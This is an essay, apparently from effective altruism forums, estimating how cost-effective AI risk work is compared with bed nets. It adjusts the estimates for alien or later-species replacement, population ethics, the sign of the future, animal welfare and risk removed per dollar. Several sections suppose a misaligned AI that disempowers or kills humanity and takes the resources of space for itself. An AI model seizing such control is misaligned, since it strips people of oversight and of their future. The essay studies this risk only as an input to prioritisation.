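In 2025, Maxime Riché used Finnveden's and Cook's models to estimate how much of humanity's share of space others would take if humanity never left Earth. Finnveden's results give 64%, which Riché treats as conservative. His best guess is 84%, measured from areas on one of Cook's graphs. Only 36% or 16% of that share would then go unclaimed, so the value of preventing extinction falls by a factor of about 3 or 6.

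These percentages depend on decision theory. Causal decision theory counts only what an act causes, while evidential decision theory also counts what the act implies about other people's choices. A large enough universe contains exact copies of any donor, on planets too far away to influence. If the donor gives to AI risk work, so do the copies, and evidential decision theory includes the good they do. This gives more weight to universes where civilisations are common, because they contain more copies.

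For example, suppose two kinds of universe are equally likely. In the sparse one, humanity can settle a region of space that nobody else would ever use. In the crowded one, copies of Earth are 100 times as common, but each can settle only a tenth as much space, and aliens would take all of that space if the copy died out.

- On causal theory, the expected amount of space is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55 regions. Extinction wastes the 0.5 from the sparse universe, so others recover only 9%.
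- On evidential theory, the total is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 100 × 0.1 = 5.5 regions. Extinction still wastes 0.5, so others recover 91%.

Riché finds the same pattern in the real models. Under causal decision theory, others would recover less than 1% with Finnveden's starting probabilities, so the adjustment nearly vanishes, and at most 50% with Cook's.

However, the self-indication assumption has the same effect as counting the copies. It makes the crowded universe 100 times as probable instead of 100 times as important, so a causal theorist who accepts it also concludes that others would recover 91%. The adjustment is small only for people who reject both evidential theory and the self-indication assumption.

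The 64% matches Finnveden's detailed results, though his summary rounds it to about 70%. It ranges from roughly 50% to 80% under different assumptions about travel speeds, planet formation and how long civilisations take to evolve. Riché leaves out Finnveden's estimate that Earth's descendants would be the first to reach 5% of the reachable universe. That is reasonable when comparing kinds of longtermist work, because the 5% reduces the value of all of them equally, but it doesn't reduce the value of bed nets for people alive today. Humanity's extinction would leave only 36% of that 5% empty, or 1.8% of the reachable universe. An estimate like Bostrom's 10^52 lives, which assumes that humanity fills the whole reachable universe, therefore has to be divided by about 56.

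The larger correction does not apply to the baseline example, because its futures lie within the Milky Way, which humanity could fill long before aliens arrived on Hanson and colleagues' timetable. Assuming 10^14 future lives, and that aliens would make as good use of the space as humans would, the cost per life saved by preventing extinction rises from $1 to about $2.80 or $6.25. The advantage over nets falls from a factor of 5,000 to 1,800 or 800.

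Combining this adjustment with a permanent background risk of 20% per century would be a mistake. Someone who thinks humanity will always face such a risk should probably expect the same for aliens, and few civilisations would then last long enough to cross between galaxies. The adjustment also leaves the advantage at 0.4 in the case where only present people count, because aliens who arrive in 200 million years do nothing for people alive now.

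### Whether aliens would use the resources equally well

The factors of 3 and 6 also require that aliens create as much value as humans would with the same resources. Riché guesses that they would create 95–99% as much, mainly because nobody knows how human or alien ancestry would affect a civilisation millions of years later. Evolution may also shape aliens and humans in similar ways. Humans probably enjoy play and learning because these helped their ancestors survive, and aliens could enjoy them for the same reason.

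Not knowing how a human or an alien future would turn out is a weak reason to value them equally, because people judge both by human values, which human descendants are more likely than aliens to share. Any intelligent species might discover the same moral truths, if there are any, but even a modest chance that what people care about is specific to humans favours a human future. Aliens might see nothing wrong with cruelty, or they might have lost control to their own AI, which would then occupy the space instead.

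People today can also try to improve humanity's future, but they cannot influence what aliens do. Riché replies that his claim is about the average value of each future, not how much anyone can change it. That is a fair reply about extinction, but the possibility of influencing the future is still a reason to care who controls it.

The table shows how the advantage of preventing extinction depends on the value of alien settlement, with 10^14 future lives.

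| Value of alien settlement compared with human settlement | Advantage if aliens would take 64% | Advantage if aliens would take 84% |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1,800 | 800 |
| 90% | 2,100 | 1,200 |
| Half | 3,400 | 2,900 |
| None | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| As bad as human settlement is good | 8,200 | 9,200 |

If alien settlement is worth half as much as human settlement, accounting for it changes the estimate by less than a factor of two, so the choice between Finnveden's and Cook's models hardly matters. Aliens would have to replace more than 90% of the lost value to lower the estimate by more than an order of magnitude.

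### Later species on Earth

Hutchinson observes in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026) that longtermists now worry less about extinction and more about dangers such as extreme concentration of power. MacAskill gave one reason in a comment on the post: if humanity died out in a biological catastrophe, another technological species would probably evolve.

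If humans died out, another technological species could have time to evolve on Earth. Complex life could survive here for about another 1.1 billion years, and the first land vertebrates appeared only about 360 million years ago. Most disasters that killed every human would leave many other mammals and birds alive, so evolution would not have to start again from single cells. But if the last step to technological intelligence was a hard one, even a billion years might not be enough, so the dispute between Mills and colleagues and defenders of hard steps also matters here.

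On the forecasting site Metaculus, 93 forecasters put the chance that another intelligent civilization would evolve after human extinction, while Earth remains, at 40% (*If humanity goes extinct, will another intelligent civilization evolve while Earth remains*, 2022). This is little more than an opinion poll, since no forecaster would be alive to learn the answer. If the 40% is right and the new species would do as well as humanity, preventing extinction is worth 60% as much as before, which lowers the advantage in the baseline example from 5,000 to 3,000. But the new species would face its own dangerous technologies, and if it had only an even chance of surviving them, the advantage would be 4,000.

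Multiplying this correction by the one for aliens gives too large a reduction, because both depend on how easily intelligence evolves. If it evolves easily, Earth will probably produce another technological species and aliens are probably common. If it doesn't, humanity may have no replacement of either kind. Most of the expected loss from extinction comes from that possibility.

### Why AI takeover is different

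An AI that took control and expanded into space would probably keep the resources for itself, so neither aliens nor a later species on Earth could replace what humanity had lost. The forum post *Alien colonization of Earth's impact the the relative importance of reducing different existential risks* points out that a pandemic that killed everyone would leave the resources for others. Allowing for replacement therefore lowers the value of preventing extinction but not of preventing this kind of takeover.

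A commenter on the post used Finnveden's rounded figures to estimate that preventing the takeover is worth about three times as much as preventing extinction, if the AI's future is worth nothing and aliens are as good as humans. With Riché's best guess, it is worth about six times as much. The baseline advantage for preventing the takeover stays at 5,000.

Riché applies this to the choice between longtermist causes. In one of his examples, people have a 50% chance of building an AI with the right goals, and others would replace 75% of humanity's value. Work against nuclear war and engineered pandemics is then worth 14% as much as the best AI safety work, compared with 56% if replacement is ignored.

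Not every AI catastrophe would lead to expansion. AI systems could destroy humanity without being able to survive on their own, since destruction alone is easier, or they might not try to expand into space. Another commenter on *Alien colonization of Earth's impact the the relative importance of reducing different existential risks* doubted that anyone should be more than 90% confident about such features of a technology that does not yet exist. If half of AI catastrophes led to expansion and the other half left space open to equally good aliens, who took 64% of it, the average loss would be 68% and the advantage would be 3,400.

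MacAskill is more confident. He thinks AI would settle the stars in essentially all the cases where it disempowers humanity, and that humans would survive in most of them. He puts the chance that an event by 2100 prevents Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars at under 1%. He thinks there is a more than 50% chance of an event that meaningfully affects the long-term value of Earth-originating civilisation, though the chance is lower if only predictable effects count. On this view, AI safety work mainly affects who will guide the future, and only rarely whether civilisation has a long-term future.

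One reader asked whether the figure of 1% allowed for mirror life, artificial organisms built from mirror-image molecules that natural defences might not recognise. The larger figure raises the harder question of whether anyone can change the future's value in a lasting way. Like Tarsney, Hutchinson suspects that preventing extinction has more lasting effects than most other work. A commenter answered that if settling space makes humanity hard to destroy, it may do the same for early institutions and values. That is plausible for values that people build into the first settlements or the AI systems that run them, but less so for ordinary political reforms.

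### Whether AI successors would have value of their own

If an AI takeover leads to a large civilisation of AI systems, the loss depends on how good that civilisation is. AI systems might have experiences, relationships and projects, and a utilitarian has no reason to value these less just because the beings are not human. Some critics of efforts to delay AI conclude that the usual longtermist case for delay relies on an unstated preference for the human species.

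Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers how to define the term. If humans matter because they are intelligent and sentient, their replacement by another species with the same qualities need not be an existential catastrophe. On this reasoning, the definition should refer to intelligent and sentient life rather than to humans. It also should not require such life to stay on Earth, since location has no moral importance in itself.

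One reply is that AI systems may not be conscious, in which case a universe full of them could be worth nothing. Another is that even conscious systems may have goals so different from human ones that they would create little of what people value. Critics respond that both possibilities need evidence, and that AI systems could live better lives than humans. Current models learn from human writing and absorb many human concepts, which makes completely alien goals somewhat less likely, although a system can understand human values without sharing them.

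For a takeover in which AI keeps all the resources, the baseline advantage is:

5,000 × (1 − value of the AI's future ÷ value of humanity's future)

Someone who thinks AI successors are equally likely to be as valuable as humans or worth nothing gets an advantage of 2,500. The advantage falls to 500 if the AI's future is worth 90% as much as humanity's on average, and to 50 if it is worth 99% as much. An AI future full of suffering would have negative value and raise the advantage above 5,000.

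Uncertainty about whether AI systems can be conscious therefore reduces the advantage by much less than an order of magnitude, unless one is also confident that conscious systems would do nearly as well as humans. The advantage disappears for someone who thinks AI successors are equally likely to be better or worse than humans, by equal amounts. That person's only reason to prevent a takeover is to protect the people alive at the time.

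## Whose welfare counts, and whether the future is good

Counting future lives raises the advantage of AI risk work over bed nets from 0.4 to 5,000 in the baseline example, even if people never leave Earth. The higher figure relies on the total view and on future lives being good on the whole.

### Four ways to value a new life

Suppose a policy would bring ten more people into existence and affect nobody else. Nine would have good lives, each with a lifetime welfare of 20, and one would have a miserable life, with a welfare of −20. A life with a welfare of zero is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it.

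- The total view adds up the welfare: 9 × 20 − 20 = 160.
- Critical-level views subtract a threshold from each new person's welfare, so a new life adds value only if it is above the threshold. With a threshold of 10, the policy is worth 9 × 10 − 30 = 60. With a threshold of 25, it is worth 9 × (−5) − 45 = −90.
- A simple person-affecting view gives zero, because nobody who exists anyway gains or loses.
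- An asymmetric view counts the bad life against the policy but does not count the good lives in its favour, which gives −20.

The table applies these results to the baseline example with 10^14 future lives. It assumes that the catastrophe is extinction, that the ten people are typical of the future, and that on the total view their average life is worth as much as a life saved by nets.

| View | Value of adding the ten people | Advantage of AI risk work over nets |
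|---|---|---|
| Total | 160 | 5,000 |
| Critical-level, threshold of 10 | 60 | 1,900 |
| Critical-level, threshold of 25 | −90 | −2,800 |
| Person-affecting | 0 | 0.4 |
| Asymmetric | −20 | −600 |

A low threshold reduces the advantage by less than an order of magnitude. A person-affecting view removes the future term, so the advantage stays at 0.4 whether the future holds 10^14 lives or 10^24. On the two views with negative results, a larger future makes preventing extinction look worse.

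Each view has implications that many people find hard to accept. The total view implies that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with excellent lives. A critical-level view can avoid this but implies that adding people with good lives can make the world worse. The asymmetric view fits the common belief that couples have no duty to have a happy child but should not have one who would suffer terribly. But any large future will contain some bad lives, so the view also implies that a painless end to humanity would be an improvement.

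### Lewis's person-affecting estimate

On person-affecting views, the deaths of people alive today still matter. Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, estimated the value of preventing extinction on that basis. The world then had 7.6 billion people with an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5, so extinction would have taken roughly 32.5 years of life from each person, or 247 billion years in total. Lewis assumed a 1% risk of extinction over the century, or 1 in 10,000 each year, and supposed that spending $1 billion a year would lower that risk by a hundredth.

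One year's spending then removes about a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, which is worth about 250,000 years of life. With a range around each input, the model's average is about 330,000 years. Lewis reports a cost of $1,500 to $26,000 per year of life, with a mean of $9,200. But $1 billion divided by 330,000 years is about $3,000 per year. The mean cost is higher because it gives heavy weight to cases where the money achieves very little. For a donor who maximises expected value, $3,000 is the better figure. At that figure, nets are 30 times as cost-effective, since they cost about $100 per year of life.

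Lewis concludes that, on a person-affecting view, reducing extinction risk is a better buy than extra healthcare spending in rich countries, but probably not the best buy available. The inputs are cautious, and a tenfold higher risk would lower the cost to about $300. A donor who rejected the conclusion because the inputs seemed too cautious would be disagreeing about the facts rather than population ethics.

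Estimates also depend on which people a person-affecting view covers. If it counts only people alive now, preventing a distant extinction is worth less than preventing an early one. If it counts everyone who will exist whatever we do, a bomb set to go off in a thousand years still does harm.

### Changing the quality of the future

Greaves and MacAskill accept that the case for preventing extinction may depend on controversial views about population. They argue that the case for AI risk work does not, because a permanent AI takeover could leave a vast civilisation in place and change how well its members live. If n people will exist either way, a critical-level view gives the improvement a value of:

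n × (better welfare − threshold) − n × (worse welfare − threshold) = n × (better welfare − worse welfare)

Critical-level views give the same result as the total view because the threshold cancels. A strict asymmetric view matches the total view only in part, because it counts an improvement in welfare from −10 to 0 in full but gives no value to one from 10 to 20.

Person-affecting views are harder to satisfy. Small changes in timing affect who is born, so a takeover would eventually produce a completely different set of people. Nobody in the worse future would have been better off in the better one, which philosophers call the non-identity problem. Greaves and MacAskill answer that a "wide" person-affecting view pairs people in one possible population with people in the other and compares their welfare. They reject "narrow" views as implausible because those views treat the two populations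 as impossible to compare. Anyone who accepts a narrow view is left with the advantage of 0.4.

The argument also requires that an AI takeover leave a large population whose welfare matters. If the AI systems killed everyone and had no experiences, the main effect would be on the number of lives, and a wide person-affecting view would again give the future no weight. Suppose half of AI catastrophes lead to a large population with lives half as good as those they replace. The advantage on a wide view is then 5,000 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1,250. If only one catastrophe in a hundred has this result, the advantage is 25. Greaves and MacAskill are therefore right that the case for AI risk work can survive a change of population ethics, but the size of its remaining advantage depends on what a takeover would be like.

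Neutrality about creating good lives may also give present people less protection than it seems to. The philosopher Katie Steele (2022) points out that, on a neutral view, enough extra future lives can offset even an extreme worsening of present ones. If adding good lives makes an outcome neither better nor worse, then harming present people while adding such lives may not count as worse either. John Broome calls this "greedy neutrality". Steele concludes that critics of longtermism would do better to challenge its factual assumptions, as Thorstad does.

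### Whether the future will be good

The total view counts bad lives as losses, so preventing extinction is good only if the future is good on balance. With 10^14 future lives, the advantage is roughly:

5,000 × (chance of a good future − chance of a bad future × how bad it is)

Here a badness of 1 means that a bad future is as bad as a good one is good.

| Chance that the future is good | Advantage if badness is 1 | Advantage if badness is 10 |
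|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4,900 | 4,450 |
| 90% | 4,000 | −500 |
| 60% | 1,000 | −17,000 |
| 50% | 0.4 | −22,500 |
| 45% | −500 | −25,000 |

If the future contains 10^24 lives, all of these figures except the 0.4 are ten billion times larger, but none changes sign. A larger future therefore makes the estimate less certain for anyone unsure of the sign.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, first consider welfare in the world today. Most people seem to find their lives worth living, but most farmed animals live on factory farms, probably in misery. For each human there are also about 10,000 wild vertebrates and at least 100 million insects and spiders, many of which die in pain soon after birth. In a model where humans and animals spread through space, total welfare is positive if each animal counts in proportion to its number of neurons, but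 negative if it counts in proportion to the square root of that number. An animal with a millionth of a human's neurons counts as a millionth of a human under the first rule and a thousandth under the second.

Some people expect the future to be good mainly because of what powerful future beings are likely to want. These beings might share the values that people today would hold after careful reflection, or care about unrelated things, but they are unlikely to want exactly the opposite. Far more people want others to be happy than want them to suffer, so a civilisation able to shape the world will probably put more effort into creating good lives than bad ones. The main danger is suffering caused as a side effect, as in factory farming, which exists because people want cheap meat rather than because they want animals to suffer.

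Future people might decide against settling space if they found that it would do harm. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think this option is worth little, because people responsible enough to hold back would probably have settled space well anyway, and cruel or indifferent rulers would go ahead. In their model, the option is worth 0.07 on a scale where the value of the future most likely lies between −0.9 and 0.9.

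They add that work against pandemics and nuclear war also prevents smaller catastrophes, which could leave the survivors with worse values or start an arms race in AI. They estimate this benefit is about half as large as that of preventing extinction. Work on misaligned AI doesn't have this benefit, because they expect such an AI to kill everyone rather than leave a damaged civilisation. But a misaligned AI would probably settle space itself, so even people who are pessimistic about humanity have a reason to prevent a takeover.

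Critics who give priority to suffering reply that some suffering is too terrible for any amount of happiness to outweigh. On the total view, enough lives barely worth living can make up for any number of people in constant torment. Someone who rejects that conclusion may think a vast future is bad even if nearly everyone in it is happy. The critics also distrust forecasts based on moral progress. Someone in 1921 who expected moral progress to prevent any large rise in human-caused suffering would have failed to foresee factory farming, and digital minds may be even harder to sympathise with than animals. These critics recommend working to reduce suffering and cooperating with people who hold other values, and they oppose making extinction more likely.

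Anthis (2022), in *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, scores the arguments for and against expecting a good future and combines the scores in several ways. The total is highly negative about 30% of the time, weakly negative 40% and weakly positive 30%. These percentages describe the results of different methods, not the chances of different futures, and Anthis warns readers not to put much trust in them.

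People prefer happiness to suffering, which is a reason to think a good future is more likely than a bad one, at least if happiness and suffering of equal intensity count equally. Factory farming shows that this reason is much weaker when those who suffer have no power. Someone who is 60% confident in a good future still gets an advantage of 1,000 if good and bad futures are equally extreme, but the table shows how quickly that advantage becomes negative if bad futures are more extreme than good ones.

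### Complete ignorance about the sign

*Axiological Cluelessness*, a preprint by Kruus (2025), considers what follows if nobody can predict whether the distant future will be good. Experts' political forecasts become little better than chance after about five years, and most population projections stop after about a century, yet longtermist estimates assume good lives for millions of years. If good and bad futures are equally likely and equally extreme, the far future has an expected value of zero, so only the lives of people alive now affect the estimate.

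Kruus applies this to Millett and Snyder-Beattie's $250 billion biosecurity programme. The years of life at stake fall from 10^16 to 4 × 10^11, a factor of 25,000. The preprint gives costs of $32 to about $395,000 per year of life, but its formula seems to use the 99% of the risk that remains instead of the 1% that the programme removes. Using 1% gives $3,125 to $39 million, and even the low end is far above the $100 for GiveWell's top charities.

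The same error affects a second result, which assumes some ability to predict the future. Kruus finds that a 50.1% chance of a mostly good future is enough for the programme to beat $100 on four of the six estimates, but the corrected threshold is about 81%.

The more lives the future could hold, the less its chance of being mostly good has to exceed 50% to produce the same expected value. According to Kruus, a 50.01% chance of a mostly good future gives 10^18 future lives the same expected value as 10^14 good ones, and with 10^24 lives a chance of 50.00000001% is enough. But a chance of 49.99999999% would make the expected value of those 10^24 lives equally negative, and nobody can tell these two probabilities apart. A donor who thinks the chance is between 45% and 60% gets an advantage of −500 to 1,000 with 10^14 lives, and an even wider range with more lives.

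Improving the quality of the future avoids this problem, because making a bad civilisation better is also good. Kruus accepts this defence of Greaves and MacAskill's argument but doubts that such improvements are as easy to achieve as near-term ones.

### Counting animals

Some alternatives to AI risk work compare better when animals' welfare is counted. A welfare range is the difference between an animal's best and worst possible welfare, relative to a human's. In Duffy's common-sense model for Rethink Priorities, which counts only the next few generations of people, hens have an average welfare range of 0.29 if they are sentient, and shrimp 0.44. Duffy also tested lower welfare ranges, from 0.01 to 0.04 for hens and 0.001 to 0.01 for shrimp. The table shows the benefit per $1,000 in equivalent years of healthy human life.

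| Work | Based on Rethink Priorities' welfare ranges | With the lower welfare ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigns for cage-free hens | 1,132 | 73 |
| Reducing ammonia on shrimp farms (a hypothetical project) | 1,471 | 18.5 |
| Stunning shrimp before slaughter | 38 | 0.5 |
| Bed nets | 19.1 | 19.1 |
| Nine existential risk projects that Duffy considers possible | 13 to 844 | 13 to 844 |

On Rethink Priorities' ranges, only the three projects that Duffy considers implausible beat the hen campaigns. None of the nine existential risk projects does, though seven of them do on the lower ranges.

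The hen campaigns are 59 times as cost-effective as nets under the first set of welfare ranges and about four times as cost-effective under the second. In the baseline example with 10^14 future lives, AI risk work is therefore 5,000 times as cost-effective as nets but 84 or 1,300 times as cost-effective as hen campaigns. With a background risk of 1% per century, it is 50 times as cost-effective as nets and 0.8 or 13 times as cost-effective as hen campaigns, so the choice of welfare ranges determines whether AI risk work or hen campaigns rank first.

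Rethink Priorities' welfare ranges are very uncertain. Its estimate for hens runs from 0.02 to 1, and the estimated value of the campaigns changes in proportion. Someone who counts the welfare of hens today should also count the welfare of animals and digital minds that may exist in the future. Counting them would change the value of AI risk work too, and could make it negative.

### Weighing ethical views against each other

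Few people are certain of any of these ethical views. One approach treats ethical uncertainty like uncertainty about facts, multiplying the value of an option on each view by the credence in that view and adding up the results. Someone with 10% credence in the total view and 90% in a person-affecting view gets an average advantage of:

0.1 × 5,000 + 0.9 × 0.4 ≈ 500

Even a credence of 0.1% in the total view gives an advantage of about 5. If there are 10^24 future lives, a credence of one in a trillion gives an advantage of about 50. The view with the largest numbers therefore determines the result, much as the high-stakes models do in Chappell's average.

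Chappell's models, though, all measure value in lives saved, whereas ethical views have no common unit. A donor with 90% credence in the total view and 10% in the asymmetric view gets an average of 0.9 × 5,000 − 0.1 × 600 = 4,440. If each bad life counts as 100 times worse under the asymmetric view, the average becomes −1,500. Neither view determines the exchange rate between them, so the donor must choose one, and the choice can reverse the ranking.

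Several other methods prevent large numbers from dominating. Suppose that a donor has $1 million, 30% credence in the total view and 70% in a person-affecting view:

- Following the most probable view sends all the money to nets. The result can depend on how the donor divides up the views, however. If the 70% is spread evenly over three versions of the person-affecting view, the total view becomes the most probable.
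- Rescaling the views so that the gap between the best and worst options is the same on each also favours nets, by 70 to 30. This gives a view that sees little difference between the options as much influence per unit of credence as one that sees an enormous difference.
- Dividing the money by credence gives $300,000 to AI risk work and $700,000 to nets.
- In a "moral parliament", imaginary delegates represent each view in proportion to its credence and bargain over what to do. Lewis points out that delegates with person-affecting views would regard extinction risk work as good but not the best, so it should get more support than if they thought it worthless.

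Reducing the number of future lives tenfold does not change the result of the first three methods, but raising the chance of an AI catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% does. The higher chance raises the advantage of AI risk work on the person-affecting view from 0.4 to 4. AI risk work is then better on both views, so it gets all the money.

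## How much risk a dollar removes

Any comparison between AI risk work and bed nets needs an estimate of how much a given sum lowers the risk. In the baseline example, $1 billion removes 1% of a 0.1% risk, or 0.001 percentage points. If it removed ten times as much, AI risk work would be ten times as cost-effective relative to bed nets, whether the future held 8 billion lives or 10^24.

People who leave out the far future also need to know how much risk a dollar removes. Jones says the case for spending 5% of GDP a year on catastrophic risk depends on "the effectiveness of such investment", and Lewis says a lot depends on the same input. In Thorstad's basic model, the value of making a century safer is proportional to the fraction of that century's risk that the work removes. Donors who use a range of probabilities can't rank the work if that range includes negative effects.

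The figure also has less direct evidence behind it than any other input, because nobody has observed spending prevent an AI catastrophe. Demographers have birth records, and surveys at least show what experts believe about the chance of catastrophe.

### Why nobody has measured it

*Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (NunoSempere, 2026) points out that a randomised trial of whether a project reduces existential risk would need many copies of the world, some with the project and some without it. Researchers could instead test intermediate results, such as whether lobbying leads to new laws, but most projects are one of a kind. Fellowships are easier to test, because an evaluator can compare applicants who just got in with those who just missed. That would show whether a fellowship produces more researchers, but not whether more researchers make AI safer.

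Many published figures also measure what reducing risk is worth, not what it costs. People often quote a price per basis point (0.01 percentage points of risk) without saying which they mean. With 8 billion people alive, removing a basis point of extinction risk saves 800,000 of them in expectation, and bed nets would save that many for $4 billion. A donor who counts only present people should pay up to $4 billion for that basis point, but this doesn't show that any project can deliver it at that price. NunoSempere compares confusing worth with cost to paying $6,000 for headphones because they are worth that much to you, when excellent ones cost under $500.

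### Published estimates in one unit

The table converts estimates of what risk reduction costs into percentage points removed per $1 billion. Three of them are new here:

- The forum user Linch guessed in 2021 that the grants then available removed a basis point for $100 million to $1 billion.
- NunoSempere guessed that the AI safety community has removed between 0.01 and 2 percentage points of risk so far, and divided this by the cost of employing its 300 to 10,000 members.
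- A first-year university student published a calculator in April 2026 that estimates the value of a career in AI safety.

The last column counts only present people and assumes that the catastrophe kills everyone. Anything above 0.0025 points puts AI risk work ahead of nets.

| Estimate | Date | Method | Points removed per $1 billion | Advantage over nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, main case | 2025 | Assumed curve for spending on the scale of GDP | 0.00001 | 0.004 |
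| Lewis | 2018 | Assumption that $1 billion a year cuts the yearly risk by a hundredth | 0.0001 | 0.04 |
| Shulman and Thornley, whole package | 2023 | Judgement about what $400 billion would prevent | 0.00025 to 0.00125 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Greaves and MacAskill | 2021 | Deliberately low judgement | 0.001 | 0.4 |
| Duffy, nine possible scenarios | 2023 | Assumed range of project results | 0.0015 to 0.07 | 0.6 to 29 |
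| Linch | 2021 | Gut feeling about available grants | 0.01 to 0.1 | 4 to 40 |
| Cross-cause model, large AI project | 2023 | A reader's calculation from the default settings | 0.03 to 0.075 | 12 to 30 |
| Career calculator, as published | 2026 | Guess that doubling research removes 5% of a 0.75% risk | 0.02 to 0.04 | 7 to 14 |
| Career calculator, with a 25% risk | 2026 | Same guess | 0.6 to 1.2 | 220 to 480 |
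| NunoSempere | 2026, written some years earlier | Guess at the whole field's effect, divided by its cost | 0.008 to 5.6 | 3 to 2,200 |

The highest figure is about 500,000 times the lowest, partly because estimates of the risk itself differ and partly because the budgets differ in size. Suppose a field has spent $1 billion so far and each doubling of the total removes the same amount of risk. The next $1 billion doubles the total once, while the next $399 billion doubles it only 8.6 times, so the average billion in the larger programme removes about a 46th as much risk as the next billion alone. The low figures from Jones and from Shulman and Thornley are therefore compatible with much higher figures for the next billion.

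The choice of average matters even within one model. In NunoSempere's model, the mean cost of removing a basis point of risk is $94 billion, but the mean amount of risk removed implies a cost of $7.4 million, about 13,000 times less. As with Lewis's estimate, a donor who maximises expected value should use the lower cost.

NunoSempere also proposes rejecting any project that costs more than about $3 billion per basis point. The limit is based on a hypothetical effort that employs 10 to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years and eliminates a 100% risk. The baseline example, at $10 billion per basis point, exceeds this limit, which shows how cautious Greaves and MacAskill's figures are.

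### The cross-cause model

In 2023 Rethink Priorities released a software model that compares projects in health, animal welfare and existential risk. Users enter a range for each input instead of a single number. For a large AI project costing roughly $8 billion to $20 billion, the default settings are:

- a 97.3% chance that the project has no effect
- if it has an effect, a 70% chance that it lowers the risk and a 30% chance that it raises it
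- if it raises the risk, harm 30% as large as the benefit would have been

The expected effect, as a share of what a successful project would achieve, is:

0.027 × (0.7 − 0.3 × 0.3) ≈ 0.016

One reader calculated from the defaults that the project would lower existential risk over the next century by about 0.6 percentage points. The reader left out the chance of harm, and including it would reduce the figure by less than half. A reduction of 0.6 points works out to $133 million to $333 million per basis point, about 80 times the $1.6 million to $4 million that NunoSempere gives.

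The model turns these inputs into an average by simulation:

1. It draws a value for each input at random from the user's range.
2. Further random draws decide whether the project has an effect, whether that effect is good, and whether a catastrophe happens.
3. If the project prevents extinction, it gets credit for all the years of life that follow, by default up to the year 3023. If it causes extinction, it loses them. In most runs it changes nothing.
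4. The model repeats this 150,000 times and averages the results.

Under the default settings, a smaller AI project lowers the risk of extinction by between 1 and 55 in a million. The project would then prevent extinction in at most about eight of the 150,000 runs, so the average depends on those few runs. Rethink Priorities finds that when users extend the period far beyond 3023, the average switches between positive and negative from one simulation to the next, and stabilizes only after billions of runs.

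More runs make the average stable, but extreme draws can still account for most of it. For example, a future in which people spread through space ten times as fast is worth about a thousand times as much as the slower one. If the faster future has a 1% chance, it accounts for 91% of the average.

The model also draws each input independently, and Rethink Priorities warns that a link between the chance of backfiring and the speed of settlement could make the expected value "massively negative". In the same example, if an effective project had only a 10% chance of helping in the fast future and a 70% chance otherwise, its overall chance of helping would fall only from 70% to 69.4%, but the average would become negative.

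Some readers thought $8 billion should have more than a 3% chance of having any effect. Rethink Priorities staff answered that money makes a difference only if it can help solve the technical problem and others wouldn't solve it anyway. Even then, someone has to persuade companies and governments to adopt the solution. But according to a comment under the organization's announcement, the staff had failed to agree on default values, and one of them told users to put "very little trust" in the ones they chose. The model is more useful for showing which inputs matter than for estimating how much risk a dollar removes.

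### Whether tractability can vary much

Donors sometimes set aside a very large problem because it might be a hundred times less tractable than a smaller one. Thomas Kwa argues that so large a difference is unusual. Kwa measures tractability as the share of a problem that people would solve by doubling the resources, takes 10% as typical, and considers a tenfold difference in each direction:

- At 1% per doubling, solving 10% of the problem takes ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources. Kwa thinks a thousandfold increase would achieve more than that on most problems that have a solution, even founding a colony on Mars.
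- At 100% per doubling, twice the resources would solve the whole problem. Large and neglected problems rarely offer such an opportunity.

Most problems should therefore fall within a hundredfold range, whereas 80,000 Hours' scale for tractability covers four orders of magnitude.

The argument assumes logarithmic returns, which Cotton-Barratt defends for problems of unknown difficulty. Suppose that solving a problem could take anything from $1 million to $1 trillion, with an equal chance for each of the six orders of magnitude in between. A doubling covers 0.3 orders of magnitude, so its chance of being the one that solves the problem is:

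0.3 ÷ 6 = 5%

By the same formula, a tractability of 10% corresponds to three orders of magnitude of uncertainty about the cost of solving a problem, and 1% corresponds to thirty. Nobody is uncertain by thirty orders of magnitude about that cost for a solvable problem, so a tractability of 1% needs another explanation, such as a high chance that the problem has no solution.

Kwa accepts several exceptions. Physics may forbid teleportation, and nobody knows how to begin working on it. Clearing a heap of rubbish has constant returns, because each load costs about the same to remove. One commenter added that doubling the world's spending on a COVID-19 vaccine would have achieved almost nothing starting from $1 million, but a great deal starting from $100 billion. AI risk could be an exception too. Another commenter cited the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety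 organisations, which saw no promising way to attack the core problem.

Converting Kwa's range into risk removed per dollar requires an estimate of the field's size. In the career calculator, the field's total research is about 15,000 researcher-years, or $1.5 billion at $100,000 per researcher-year. If the risk is 10%, $1 billion would remove 0.07 to 7 percentage points of risk at tractabilities of 1% to 100%. If the risk is 0.1%, $1 billion would remove 0.0007 to 0.07 percentage points, and the baseline's 0.001 is near the bottom of that range.

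Kwa's argument makes the lowest estimates in the table hard to defend for the next billion dollars, unless the risk is very low or AI is one of the exceptions. But a hundredfold range is still wide enough to change whether AI or nets ranks higher. If the risk is 0.1% and only present people count, spending on AI ranges from 0.3 to 27 times as cost-effective as spending on nets.

### Research years as a substitute for risk

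Some organisations measure research instead of estimating risk. The Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) evaluates events meant to draw machine learning researchers into safety work. It uses a unit called the quality-adjusted research year. One unit is a year's work today by an average research scientist on adversarial robustness, the study of how to stop people from fooling AI systems. Work on a more relevant topic or by a more able person counts for more, and later work counts for less.

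| Programme | Cost | Research years gained | Research years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social event at a major conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Workshop at the same conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Prize for detecting trojans (hidden flaws planted in AI systems) | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Funding a talented scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Funding a talented PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

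A year of one scientist's work can count as 84 research years because the model assumes that the scientist is ten times as able as average and that trojans research is ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. The social event costs only about $15 per person and attracts professors, each of whom the model counts as ten scientists, so it does well even if it shifts their later research only slightly towards safety.

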